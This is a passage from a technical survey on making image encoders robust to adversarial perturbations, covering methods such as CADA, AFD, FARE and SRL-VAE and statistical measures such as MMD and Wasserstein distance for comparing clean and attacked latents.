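The extractor is trained to increase the same quantity. (The paper's final formula reverses these roles, which would train the discriminator to be wrong.) For clean and attacked densities p and q, the best discriminator is D = p/(p + q), and its loss is

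½ − ¼ ∫ (p − q)² / (p + q) dz

This is 0 if the distributions don't overlap and reaches its maximum of ½ only if they are equal. So in principle the extractor has to match the whole distribution, not just its mean and covariance, but in practice it only has to remove the differences that a small discriminator has learned to detect.

To keep the classes apart, Hou and colleagues give the discriminator a second output, which predicts the true class of each adversarial image. Their method, CADA, adds the loss of this output to the discriminator loss and the usual classification loss on clean images.

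Despite its name, this loss doesn't require clean and attacked latents to match class by class. Suppose an attack swaps the latents of cats and trucks, as in the earlier example. The discriminator can't distinguish clean latents from attacked ones. The classifier's loss covers only clean pictures, and the classifier labels all of those correctly. The second output trains only on attacked latents, so it learns the swapped labels. No term penalises the swap, although the classifier gets every attacked picture wrong. Training the classifier itself on the attacked latents, as Song and colleagues do, penalises the swap.

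CADA's reported results suggest that no such swap occurred. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, Hou and colleagues report 71.59% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 48.96% for ordinary adversarial training. That would put a small network from 2020 within about two points of the current RobustBench leader, but they tested it only with FGSM, PGD and BIM. BIM is PGD without the random start, yet the ordinary adversarially trained network scored 33.18% under BIM and 48.96% under PGD. A random start should change accuracy much less than that, so at least one of the attacks was probably badly tuned. On CIFAR-100, CADA beat the best rival under PGD by only 0.13 points, though its clean accuracy was 8.5 points higher.

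*Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses class labels to find what the attack added to a latent. The method starts with a network trained on clean images and fine-tunes it on attacked ones, which is quicker than adversarial training from scratch. The researchers found that the distance between clean and attacked latents tended to grow during fine-tuning in three earlier methods of this kind.

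Their method, AFD, applies two linear maps to the attacked latent z = f(a(x)). M₁z should keep what belongs to the picture, and M₂z should collect what the attack has confused. With the distance d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v), training combines four terms:

- the classification loss of M₁z on the true label;
- 25 · d(M₁z, f₀(x)), which pulls M₁z towards the clean latent from the original network f₀;
- −0.25 · d(M₁z, M₂z), which pushes M₁z away from M₂z;
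- 0.05 times the classification loss of M₂z on the most likely wrong label, which trains only M₂.

After training, the defender merges M₁ into the classifier and discards M₂, so the network is no larger than before. Attackers can use its gradients as usual, which makes its AutoAttack results easier to trust than a purifier's.

On CIFAR-10 with a small network (ResNet-18), fine-tuning alone gave 45.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The pull towards the clean latent raised this to 46.81%, the two maps to 46.88%, and everything together to 47.40%. The separation is incomplete, because the classifier still labelled 39.05% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly from M₂z. On clean CIFAR-100 pictures, it labelled 58.17% correctly from M₂z and 65.69% from M₁z. M₂z therefore contains much useful information about the picture, and pushing M₁z away from it may remove some of that information.

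### Holding each attacked picture to its clean latent

AFD's second term is a pairwise comparison, and Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, make such a comparison the entire loss. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder f without any labels. If f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, the loss for a picture x is

L = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

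This single term does two jobs. The attacker may choose δ = 0, so a clean latent can move at most √L from its original position. An attacked latent is also within √L of that position, and by the triangle inequality

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2√L

When the loss is small, each adversarial image's latent is therefore close to that of its clean version, and the clean latents are almost unchanged. The fixed target also keeps the extractor from giving every image the same latent, which CRoPD's contrastive loss needs other images to prevent.

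A theorem in the paper shows that small changes to a latent also preserve its similarity to texts. The underlying inequality holds for any two vectors, so it covers attacked latents too. For any text latent t,

|cos(f(x + δ), t) − cos(f₀(x), t)| ≤ 2√L / ‖f₀(x)‖

If the original encoder's top class leads by more than twice this amount, no change within the budget can alter the label. However, training searches for the maximum with ten steps of PGD, which may miss it and make the measured loss too low. Only a certified extractor has a proven upper limit on this loss.

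FARE was a response to TeCoA, a 2023 method that trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet pictures with the names of their classes. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that TeCoA may distort a latent's similarity to text outside the ImageNet classes, which the training doesn't constrain. It may also change the latent's length, because cosine similarity ignores length. Both matter for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, language models that use CLIP latents to describe pictures and answer questions about them.

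The table gives LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tests. LLaVA itself received no further training.

| Image encoder | Budget in training | Clean pictures | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
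| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

For the same training budget, FARE did better than TeCoA in every column but one. The exception was OpenFlamingo at 4/255, where the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 scored 11.9 and its TeCoA counterpart scored 13.3. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

### Since FARE

FARE penalizes a shift towards a wrong class and a harmless shift of the same length equally. Much of the work since 2025 tries to combine its protection of clean latents with guidance from text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits FARE with reducing TeCoA's overfitting but adds language back into the training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) computes its training attacks from richer descriptions of each class, so that the attacks depend less on the exact wording. *Robustness in Both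 Domains* (2025) instead extends FARE's approach to CLIP's text encoder.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) drops the ImageNet classes and matches attacked web images with their own captions, as CLIP's original training did with clean images. At a very small budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one on CIFAR-10, its average robust accuracy over several datasets and three attacks was 35.61%. Regularising the latents and class scores of attacked images raised this to 38.39%, with 55.84% clean accuracy. The paper reports higher average robustness than earlier fine-tuning methods, but FARE had the best clean accuracy in its comparison.

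The most recent successor is CARE, from July 2026. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, argue that TeCoA does well on classes it trained on but struggles with new ones, while FARE transfers better but is weaker on the known classes. CARE trains one encoder with each loss, both starting from the same CLIP. Each also gets a term that keeps it close to the other:

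- the FARE encoder's class scores for a clean picture should point in the same direction as the TeCoA encoder's;
- the TeCoA encoder's latent for a clean picture should point in the same direction as the FARE encoder's.

After every training step, the method moves a third encoder's weights slightly towards a weighted average of the other two encoders' weights. The third encoder is the final model. The extra loss terms are needed because averaging two networks' weights works badly once those weights have become too different. These terms involve only clean pictures, so any robustness must come from the two original losses. Nguyen and colleagues report that CARE outperforms both encoders trained separately, on image classification and on tasks that combine pictures and text.

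### Hardening the encoder of Stable Diffusion

The encoder of Stable Diffusion is a special case, because the diffusion network and the decoder behind it expect latents of a particular form. Lee and colleagues retrain only the encoder and keep the decoder g fixed. Their method, SRL-VAE, uses ten-step PGD to find the change, within 8/255, that makes the reconstructed picture worst. It then minimises

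w · ( ‖μ(x) − μ₀(x)‖² + ‖log σ²(x) − log σ₀²(x)‖² ) + difference between g(f(a(x))) and x

Here μ and σ² are the encoder's mean and variance, and the subscript 0 marks the original encoder. The first term keeps the latents of clean images close to those from the original encoder. The second compares images pixel by pixel and by their features in another trained network.

Unlike FARE, SRL-VAE never compares an attacked latent with a clean one. If two latents decode to the same output, the loss does not penalize an attack that moves an image from one to the other. The diffusion network processes the latent before the decoder does, so a difference that the decoder ignores could still affect the diffusion network.

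The measured improvement is still large. Lee and colleagues edited 100 ImageNet pictures that had protective perturbations and compared the results with edits of the unprotected originals. With the retrained encoder, FID fell from 221.1 to 68.42 for pictures protected with PhotoGuard and from 146.1 to 60.50 for those protected with Mist. Both tools target ordinary encoders, so an attack designed for the retrained one would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues also report no classification accuracy, so it is unclear how much SRL-VAE would help a purifier.

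### The cost in clean accuracy

A close match can require the extractor to discard useful information. Suppose a clean image of a cat and a clean image of a dog are so similar that an attacker can turn either one into the same image v within the budget. If the extractor f matches latents exactly for every allowed change, then f(cat) = f(v) = f(dog), and no classifier that uses these latents can tell the cat from the dog. The faint details that distinguish them may be reliable in clean images, but an extractor that ignores every change of that size can't use them. A larger budget makes more details unusable, which fits the LLaVA results, where raising FARE's training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered the clean score from 71.1 to 65.0.

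On CIFAR-10, however, most of the loss seems to come from training on attacked pictures, and the matching terms add little. The table compares each method with a version of adversarial training from the same paper. For Zhou and colleagues, this is fine-tuning on attacked pictures without the additional terms. All accuracies are percentages.

| Method | Test attack | Clean, without matching | Clean, with matching | Under attack, without matching | Under attack, with matching |
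|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDA, trained with FGSM | PGD, 4/255 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 49.5 | 58.1 |
| ATDA, trained with PGD | PGD, 4/255 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 53.0 | 60.2 |
| CADA | 20-step PGD, about 8/255 | 86.28 | 86.55 | 48.96 | 71.59 |
| AFD | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 83.93 | 84.88 | 45.48 | 47.40 |

Hou and colleagues' undefended network had 92.66% clean accuracy, about six points more than either of their defended networks. The gains in robustness are less certain than this small loss of clean accuracy. AFD is the only method here with an AutoAttack result, and its gain of about two points is by far the smallest.

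Adversarial fine-tuning can harm CLIP more, because people use it for classes and tasks that the fine-tuning pictures don't cover. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025), a survey of defences for models like CLIP, reports that when researchers applied standard adversarial training to CLIP on ImageNet, robustness on ImageNet improved but accuracy on 15 other datasets collapsed. One response, PMG-AFT, feeds each attacked picture to both the original CLIP and the fine-tuned one, and penalises the KL divergence between their class probabilities. This constrains the latents only through the class names used in training, so FARE's anchor is stricter.

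Lee and colleagues found that training Stable Diffusion's encoder to ignore adversarial changes barely harmed its handling of clean pictures. On a standard set of photographs, the FID of the reconstructions improved from 8.79 to 7.92, though a measure of perceived difference worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Without the term that holds clean latents in place, FID rose to 15.46. Giving that term less weight made the encoder more robust to PhotoGuard, so there is still a trade-off between robustness and quality on clean pictures.

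### Fitting only the training attack

ARN was meant to handle unfamiliar attacks, and it partly does. Trained only on two forms of PGD, it had an error rate of 38.94% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 53.66% for adversarial training. But these attacks targeted only the classifier. When the attacker used BPDA to account for ARN, ARN's error rate was 60.47%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its error rate was 2.38% under AutoAttack aimed at the classifier alone, but under PGD with full access to ARN it was 58.52% in one setting and 99.95% in another.

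This is largely because ARN was trained on adversarial images made by attacking the classifier, so its encoder was never trained on attacks against itself. The ARN paper suggests giving the attacker access to ARN during training as a future improvement. ATDA, CADA, AFD and FARE already do something similar by computing new attacks on the network as it trains.

Training on more kinds of attack can improve the defense against the added attacks but weaken it against others. Adding an attack that bends the image to ARN's training lowered its error rate on MNIST under that attack from 9.08% to 6.52%, but raised it under PGD from 1.85% to 3.66%. The ARN paper advises defenders to choose training attacks that roughly cover the ones they expect and to retrain when new attacks appear. Retraining only after a new attack appears leaves its first victims unprotected.

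FARE depends less on guessing the attacker's goal because its training attack moves the latent as far as possible in any direction. If the true worst-case loss were small, it would limit every attack within the budget, whether the attacker wanted a wrong label or a false caption. The defender still has to guess the budget. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce a text of the attacker's choice, only the encoders trained at 4/255 resisted completely.

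## How is the difference between two sets of latents measured?

Most of the penalties used to train an extractor can also be used to evaluate it afterwards. A penalty only has to push training in the right direction, but the value of a measurement has to be interpretable, even when it is computed from a limited sample of latents.

The clean latents are u₁, …, uₙ and the adversarial latents are v₁, …, vₙ, where uᵢ comes from image i and vᵢ from its attacked version. One example is enough to illustrate every measure. A cat image has the clean latent −1, a truck image has +1, and an attack moves both to 0. The clean distribution then has half its mass at −1 and half at +1, while the adversarial distribution has all its mass at 0.

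Even two random samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance, so several of the measures below are well above zero for them. A tester therefore needs a baseline from the same measure computed between two separate sets of clean latents of the same size.

### Comparing each image with its own attacked version

The mean paired displacement is

D = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − uᵢ‖

In the example both latents move by 1, so D = 1. Computing D requires one distance per image. A value of zero means that every pair of latents matches, but a large value doesn't prove that the distributions differ, because latents can swap positions within a class without changing the distribution.

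The number depends on the scale of the latents, so it has to be compared with other distances. Two natural choices are the average distance between clean latents of the same class and that between clean latents of different classes. The clean cat and truck latents are 2 apart, so the attack has moved each latent by half of the between-class distance. Each class has only one latent here, so the within-class distance is zero and the ratio to it is undefined.

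With long latents, both ratios can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a latent has 512 coordinates, each with variance 1 within a class, and the centres of the cats and the trucks are 6 apart. Two random cats are then about 32 apart, because small differences add up over 512 coordinates. If an attack moves every cat 3 straight towards the centre of the trucks, the displacement is only 9% of this within-class distance. But the boundary halfway between the centres is 3 from the centre of the cats, so the error rate on cats rises from 0.1% to 50%. It helps to also report the displacement along the line between the class centres as a share of the distance from the class centre to the boundary, which is 1 in this example.

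Cosine similarity compares directions instead of positions:

average over i of uᵢ · vᵢ / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ‖)

Cosine similarity takes just as little compute, but it ignores any change in length. In the example it is undefined, because a latent of 0 has no direction. It also needs a baseline. If every latent is the sum of a shared vector of length 2 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it, the latents of two unrelated images typically have a similarity of 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 between clean and attacked versions of an image would then be no higher than between unrelated images. Subtracting the mean clean latent from all latents first removes most of this effect.

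### Maximum mean discrepancy

The remaining distances don't require matching each adversarial latent to its clean counterpart. One is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012). MMD is the largest difference, over a chosen family of smooth functions, between a function's average on the clean latents and its average on the adversarial ones.

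A kernel k(u, v), which is a formula for how similar two latents are, defines the family. It also removes the need to search for the best function:

MMD² = average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 · average k(u, v)

Here u and u′ are independent clean latents, and v and v′ are independent adversarial latents. MMD is large when latents from the same source resemble each other more than latents from different sources do.

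With the linear kernel k(u, v) = u · v, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two means. Both means are 0 in the example, so MMD is 0, even though every clean latent is far from every adversarial one.

With the Gaussian kernel k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2), the three averages are:

- clean with clean: two of the four pairs compare a latent with itself and score 1, and the other two score e⁻² = 0.135, so the average is 0.568;
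- adversarial with adversarial: every pair scores 1;
- clean with adversarial: every pair is 1 apart and scores e^(−1/2) = 0.607.

This gives MMD² = 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355.

That calculation includes "diagonal terms", in which a latent is paired with itself. They belong there if the two clean latents make up the whole distribution. If the latents are only a sample, the diagonal terms make the result too large on average. The unbiased estimator of Gretton and colleagues omits them. For n clean and m adversarial latents it is

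[1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(uᵢ, uⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(vᵢ, vⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ k(uᵢ, vⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out i = j. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the same formula as the unbiased estimate with the least variance.

For the four latents in the example, the result is 0.135 + 1 − 1.213 = −0.078. The estimator is right on average, although a single estimate of the squared distance can be negative, as it is here. If a tester draws two clean latents at random, half of the draws contain one of each value and give −0.078. The other half contain the same value twice and give 0.787. The mean is 0.355, which is the true value. Including the diagonal terms would raise the mean to 0.571.

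### Choosing the kernel

The general Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖u − v‖²/(2σ²)), where the bandwidth σ (sigma) sets how far apart two latents can be and still count as similar. In the example, squared MMD with diagonal terms depends heavily on σ.

| Bandwidth σ | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.00007 |

Gretton and colleagues explain that the Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", which means the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. This holds for any bandwidth, but with a bandwidth of 10, sampling error would hide the difference. A very small bandwidth can also fail. If no two latents in the samples are identical, the kernel value is close to zero for every pair, and so is the unbiased estimate, even for very different distributions.

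Comparing extractors at a fixed bandwidth is also misleading. In the example, shrinking all the latents tenfold lowers squared MMD from 0.355 to 0.00007 at σ = 1, but the clean and adversarial latents are as easy to separate as before. A common remedy is to set σ to the median pairwise distance between the pooled latents. The six distances in the example are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the median is 1, the bandwidth used in the worked calculation.

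Polynomial kernels detect more kinds of difference than the linear kernel but fewer than the Gaussian. The kernel (1 + u · v)² compares means and covariances, and gives a squared MMD of 1 in the example. But it gives 0 for the two distributions that ATDA's penalties did not distinguish, one with latents at −1 and +1 and the other with latents that follow N(0, 1). The Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives 0.044 for this pair.

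A kernel can also compare images through the features of a trained network. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, use

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) · s(x, y) + ε₀] · q(x, y)

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features from a late layer of the classifier, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and ε₀ is a constant between 0 and 1 that keeps the whole kernel characteristic. They choose the bandwidths and ε₀ to maximise the estimate of squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, which makes a real difference more likely to show up. This tuning has to use different latents from the final measurement, or it will also pick out chance differences. (Earlier work with plain Gaussian kernels had concluded that MMD could not detect attacks, a dispute that the next section takes up.)

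MMD compares every pair of latents, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sample size. With 1,000 latents from each source, there are about 2 million pairs, which a computer handles easily. For larger samples, Gretton and colleagues offer a version whose computation grows in proportion to the sample size, and *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) approximates the kernel instead.

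The faster version of the MMD test is much less sensitive. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, tried to distinguish papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning. The full MMD test detected the difference in 90.6% of trials, and the faster one in 26.2%.

### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance uses only the means and the covariance matrices C of the two samples:

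d² = ‖mean of u − mean of v‖² + tr( C_clean + C_adv − 2 (C_clean · C_adv)^½ )

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The FID values in earlier sections are this squared distance, computed on the latents of a standard image network called Inception. For latents that are single numbers, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the example the means are equal and the standard deviations are 1 and 0, so d² = 1. (This divides by n when computing the variance. Dividing by n − 1, as many programs do, gives 2, but the choice makes little difference in large samples.)

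Like ATDA's penalties, the Fréchet distance is zero whenever the means and covariances match, even if the distributions differ in shape.

Computing an FID-style score takes time proportional to the number of latents, plus about d³ operations for the matrix square root when the latents have d coordinates. The estimate is also too high in small samples. For two samples of 1,000 latents from the same distribution, with 512 coordinates of variance 1, the squared distance between the means alone averages 2 · 512/1,000, or about 1.02, and the covariance term adds more. A score of 1 could therefore be sampling noise, and only a comparison with the clean baseline would show this.

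### Wasserstein and sliced Wasserstein distance

For two samples of equal size, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance under the best one-to-one pairing:

W₁ = min over pairings j of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − v_j(i)‖

In the example, every clean latent is at distance 1 from every adversarial one, so any pairing gives 1. The value has the same units as the latents and can be judged by the same yardsticks as paired displacement. As shown earlier, it cannot exceed the paired displacement.

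It is the natural measure when a theory limits how far a network can stretch distances. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to limit how much a classifier's average loss can change when the attacked distribution changes. The Lipschitz bound given earlier for decoders also applies to extractors. On CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by up to 8/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so the image's clean and attacked latents are at most 1.74 · L apart, where L is the extractor's Lipschitz constant. *Ignition Phase* hypothesises that ordinary training before adversarial training reduces the distance between clean and adversarial features, perhaps by lowering L.

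Finding the best pairing exactly takes about n³ operations, so it is slow for tens of thousands of latents. Sampling error is a worse problem. In the 512-coordinate example, two random latents from the same class are about 32 apart, and even the nearest of 1,000 is typically about 29 away. The estimated distance between two clean samples of 1,000 would therefore be at least about 29, although the true distance is 0. A trained network's latents usually vary mainly along far fewer directions, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

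The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids most of this by reducing latents to single numbers. The tester draws a random direction θ of length 1, computes θ · u and θ · v for every latent, sorts both lists, and averages the absolute differences between numbers at the same position. Repeating this for K directions and averaging gives

SW = (1/K) Σ W₁(θₖ · u, θₖ · v)

Sorting takes only about n log n operations per direction. The example has just two directions, +1 and −1, and both give 1.

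For long latents, the sliced Wasserstein distance is much smaller than the ordinary one. If every latent shifts by 1 in the same direction, W₁ is 1, but with 512 coordinates the sliced distance averages 0.035 because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the shift. When averaged over all directions, the sliced distance is zero only if the two distributions are equal. With only a few hundred random directions, though, sampling error may obscure a difference confined to one or two coordinates.

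### Training a classifier to tell them apart

The most direct measure is to check whether a second classifier can distinguish clean latents from adversarial ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe five steps:

1. Label every clean latent 0 and every adversarial latent 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
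5. Compare this accuracy with the range that guessing would produce.

In the example, a classifier that labels a latent "clean" when it is more than ½ away from 0 is always right. A classifier with a single cut-off can reach at most 75% accuracy. For instance, if it labels everything above ½ "clean", it gets +1 and both zeros right but −1 wrong.

If the two sets differ in size, plain accuracy is misleading. With 90% clean latents, a classifier that labels every latent clean is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on clean latents and on adversarial ones, is only 50%. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) points out that ordinary training minimises the overall error, and suggests adjusting the classifier's cut-off to minimise the average of the two error rates instead.

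Balanced accuracy has a simple link to total variation. Let A be the set of latents that the classifier calls clean. Its accuracy is P(A) on clean latents and 1 − Q(A) on adversarial ones, so its balanced accuracy is

p = ½ + ½ [P(A) − Q(A)]

The bracket is at most TV(P, Q), and therefore

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2p − 1

A true balanced accuracy of 60% implies a total variation of at least 0.2. This lower bound equals the total variation for the best possible classifier and is smaller for any other. In the example, the single cut-off gives a bound of 0.5, while the better classifier gives 1, the correct value. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the two sets match, because a more flexible classifier might still find a difference.

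"True" accuracy means accuracy on an unlimited supply of new latents. With a test set of 1,000 latents, half from each source, the standard error of a measured accuracy of 60% is

√(0.6 · 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155

or about 1.5 percentage points. The true accuracy is then probably between 57% and 63%, and the lower limit on total variation is between 0.14 and 0.26. For a classifier that only guesses, Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the measured accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4 · 1,000). It exceeds 52.6% only 5% of the time, so that is the cut-off for a test at the 5% level. By their formula for the test's sensitivity, it detects a true accuracy of 55% in 94% of cases, but a true accuracy of 52% in only 35%.

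*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) identifies two drawbacks of measuring with a classifier. The latents used for training can't count towards the result, which makes the method unsuitable for small samples. The test also loses sensitivity because each test latent is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so accuracy changes only in steps. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training latents, which leaves fewer for the test. In their experiments, a small network with one hidden layer of 20 units was enough, and it told the Bayesian papers from the deep learning ones in every trial. With their method, the tester can also see where the two sets differ by inspecting the latents that the classifier labels most confidently.

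The clean and adversarial versions of an image should both go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise, a test latent may have a nearly identical latent with the opposite label in the training set, and a classifier that relies on nearby latents will mislabel the test latent. The more closely the pairs match, the further this can push accuracy below 50%.

### The permutation test

The accuracy of a guessing classifier has a known distribution, but for the other measures the tester has to find out how large a value chance alone can produce. The permutation test does this by shuffling:

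1. Compute the measure between the clean and the adversarial sample.
2. Pool all the latents, shuffle them, and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the measure between these groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 N times, and count the number b of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the first one.

The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

If P and Q are equal, the original division is no different from a random one, and a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time.

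Four latents are too few for such a test. There are six ways to choose which two of the example's latents to call clean. Two of them, including the real division, separate ±1 from the zeros and give a squared MMD of 0.355. The other four give 0.432, so all six values are at least as large as the real one and the p-value is 1. With 20 clean latents, ten at each of −1 and +1, and 20 adversarial latents at 0, squared MMD is still 0.355, but fewer than 3 in a million of the possible divisions reach that value. With N = 999 random shuffles, almost certainly none will reach it, so b = 0 and p = 0.001.

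The simpler formula b/N would have given p = 0. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that it understates the p-value by about 1/N. This does little harm in a single test but can be serious across many tests. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none made any difference. No correction for the number of tests can remove these false alarms. The published algorithm of Gao and colleagues uses the simpler formula.

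The test assumes that the latents are independent. Attacks easily violate this assumption, because the clean and adversarial latents of the same image tend to vary together. Shuffling breaks up these pairs, so the shuffled values can't be fairly compared with the original one. The simplest solution is to take the clean latents from one set of images and the adversarial latents from another.

Making several attacked versions of one image also makes the samples dependent. Gao and colleagues generated four from each CIFAR-10 test image and found that an MMD test with ordinary shuffling then exceeded its intended 5% false-alarm rate. They replaced the shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which leaves the latents in order and multiplies the terms of the MMD sum by correlated random numbers.

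A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if P and Q were equal. With enough latents, even a negligible difference between P and Q gives a tiny p-value, so the p-value doesn't measure how large the difference is.

### Measuring class by class

A pooled measure can improve while classification gets worse. In *Associative Domain Adaptation*, Haeusser, Frerix and colleagues (2017) trained networks on labelled photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. A network trained to reduce MMD between the latents of the two datasets reached an MMD of 0.040. Another, whose training loss also used the class labels of the house numbers, had an MMD of 0.211. Its error rate on the handwritten digits was 2.40%, but the first network's was 28.48% in one table of the paper and 34.06% in another. This experiment compared two datasets, not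 clean and adversarial images, but a pooled measure is calculated the same way in both cases.

To measure class by class, the tester groups the latents by the true class of the image and computes the measure within each group. The average of these values, weighted by the class shares πₖ, corresponds to the bounds on accuracy in earlier sections. The largest value is also worth reporting, because one badly affected class may not be apparent from the average.

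In the example, the cat moves from −1 to 0 and the truck from +1 to 0. MMD with a linear kernel was 0 for the pooled latents, but it is 1 within each class because the opposite movements of the two classes no longer cancel out.

Splitting the data by class makes each measurement noisier. If 1,000 test latents cover ten classes equally, each class has 100, and the standard error of a randomly guessing classifier's accuracy rises from 1.6 to 5 percentage points. Ten tests at the 5% level also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and the two sets of latents don't differ. The usual correction requires p ≤ 0.005 in each class, which takes at least 199 shuffles per class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same correction takes at least 19,999 shuffles per class.

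A single test can cover all the classes if the kernel includes the class label. Let the kernel be k(u, v) when the two images have the same true class and 0 otherwise. Then

MMD² = Σₖ πₖ² · MMD²(Pₖ, Qₖ)

which is zero only if every class matches, as long as k is characteristic. In the example it is (¼ + ¼) · 0.787 = 0.393.

### What the nearest neighbours reveal

These measures show that a class has moved, but not where. To find out where, the tester can take the clean latents nearest to each attacked latent, excluding the image's own clean version, and look up their true classes. A table with the attacked images' classes as rows and their neighbours' classes as columns shows which classes the attack has mixed up. If an attack swaps all the cats and trucks, the neighbours of attacked cats are all trucks, and if it swaps 30% of each, 70% of neighbours are from the correct class. In the main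 example, the attacked latents at 0 are equally far from the cat and the truck, so the classes tie.

Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, use a finer version. They rank the neighbours of each latent by distance and record the rank of the first one from a different class. A high number means the latent is deep inside its own class. In ResNet-50, a standard network, the average rank with 80 images per class was about 50 for elephants but only 12 for bicycles. Accuracy was nearly the same for the two classes, at 98.75% and 97.50%, and they warn that their measure doesn't indicate accuracy.

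A neighbour-based measure can detect an exchange of classes only if the neighbours are clean latents. After a complete exchange, the latents of attacked cat images are still next to each other, so their ranks among attacked latents alone would not change.

Neighbour ranks and labels also don't measure absolute distance, a limitation that Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, the latents move outwards from ±1 to ±2, but each attacked latent still has neighbours of the right class.

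The table gives the value of each measure in the main example and the kind of match that it tests.

| Measure | Pooled | Within each class | Match it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired displacement | 1 | 1 | Pairwise | Whether the movement is towards a wrong class |
| Cosine similarity | undefined | undefined | Pairwise, direction only | Changes in length |
| Squared MMD, linear kernel | 0 | 1 | Overall or class-by-class, means only | Any difference that leaves the means equal |
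| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.355 | 0.787 | Overall or class-by-class | Differences much finer or much broader than the bandwidth |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 1 | 1 | Overall or class-by-class, means and covariances only | Differences in shape, such as two clusters against one |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 1 | 1 | Overall or class-by-class | Small differences between long latents, which sampling error hides |
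| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 | Overall or class-by-class | Differences in only a few directions |
| Accuracy of a suitable classifier | 100% | 100% | Overall or class-by-class | Differences too complex for the classifier to learn |
| Labels of the nearest clean latents | tie | – | None fully, but reveals exchanged classes | Movement that keeps the same neighbours |

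## When does a small measured difference show that the extractor is robust?

A small measured difference is evidence of robustness only if the same test would have revealed a large one. Between 2017 and 2026, four groups of researchers used MMD to compare clean inputs with attacked ones. None of the classifiers had a defence, so there was a difference to find, but the results ranged from near-certain detection to no detection.

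### The dispute over MMD

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied MMD with a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs, without a feature extractor. The inputs were handwritten digits from MNIST, descriptions of Android apps, and medical measurements. They ran each test 200 times at the 5% level and counted an attack as "confidently detected" only if all 200 runs showed a difference. Fifty attacked inputs were enough for most combinations of data, model and attack. On MNIST, detecting FGSM with a budget of 0.275 required 50 images, and detecting an attack that changed about 20 pixels per image required 100. An attack on a decision tree, which changed about one pixel per image, went undetected even with 500.

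Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The test correctly found no difference between two sets of clean images. But it also found no difference between clean and attacked images, whether they used 100 images or, on CIFAR-10, all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial images without significant modification. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks of this kind defeat their approach.

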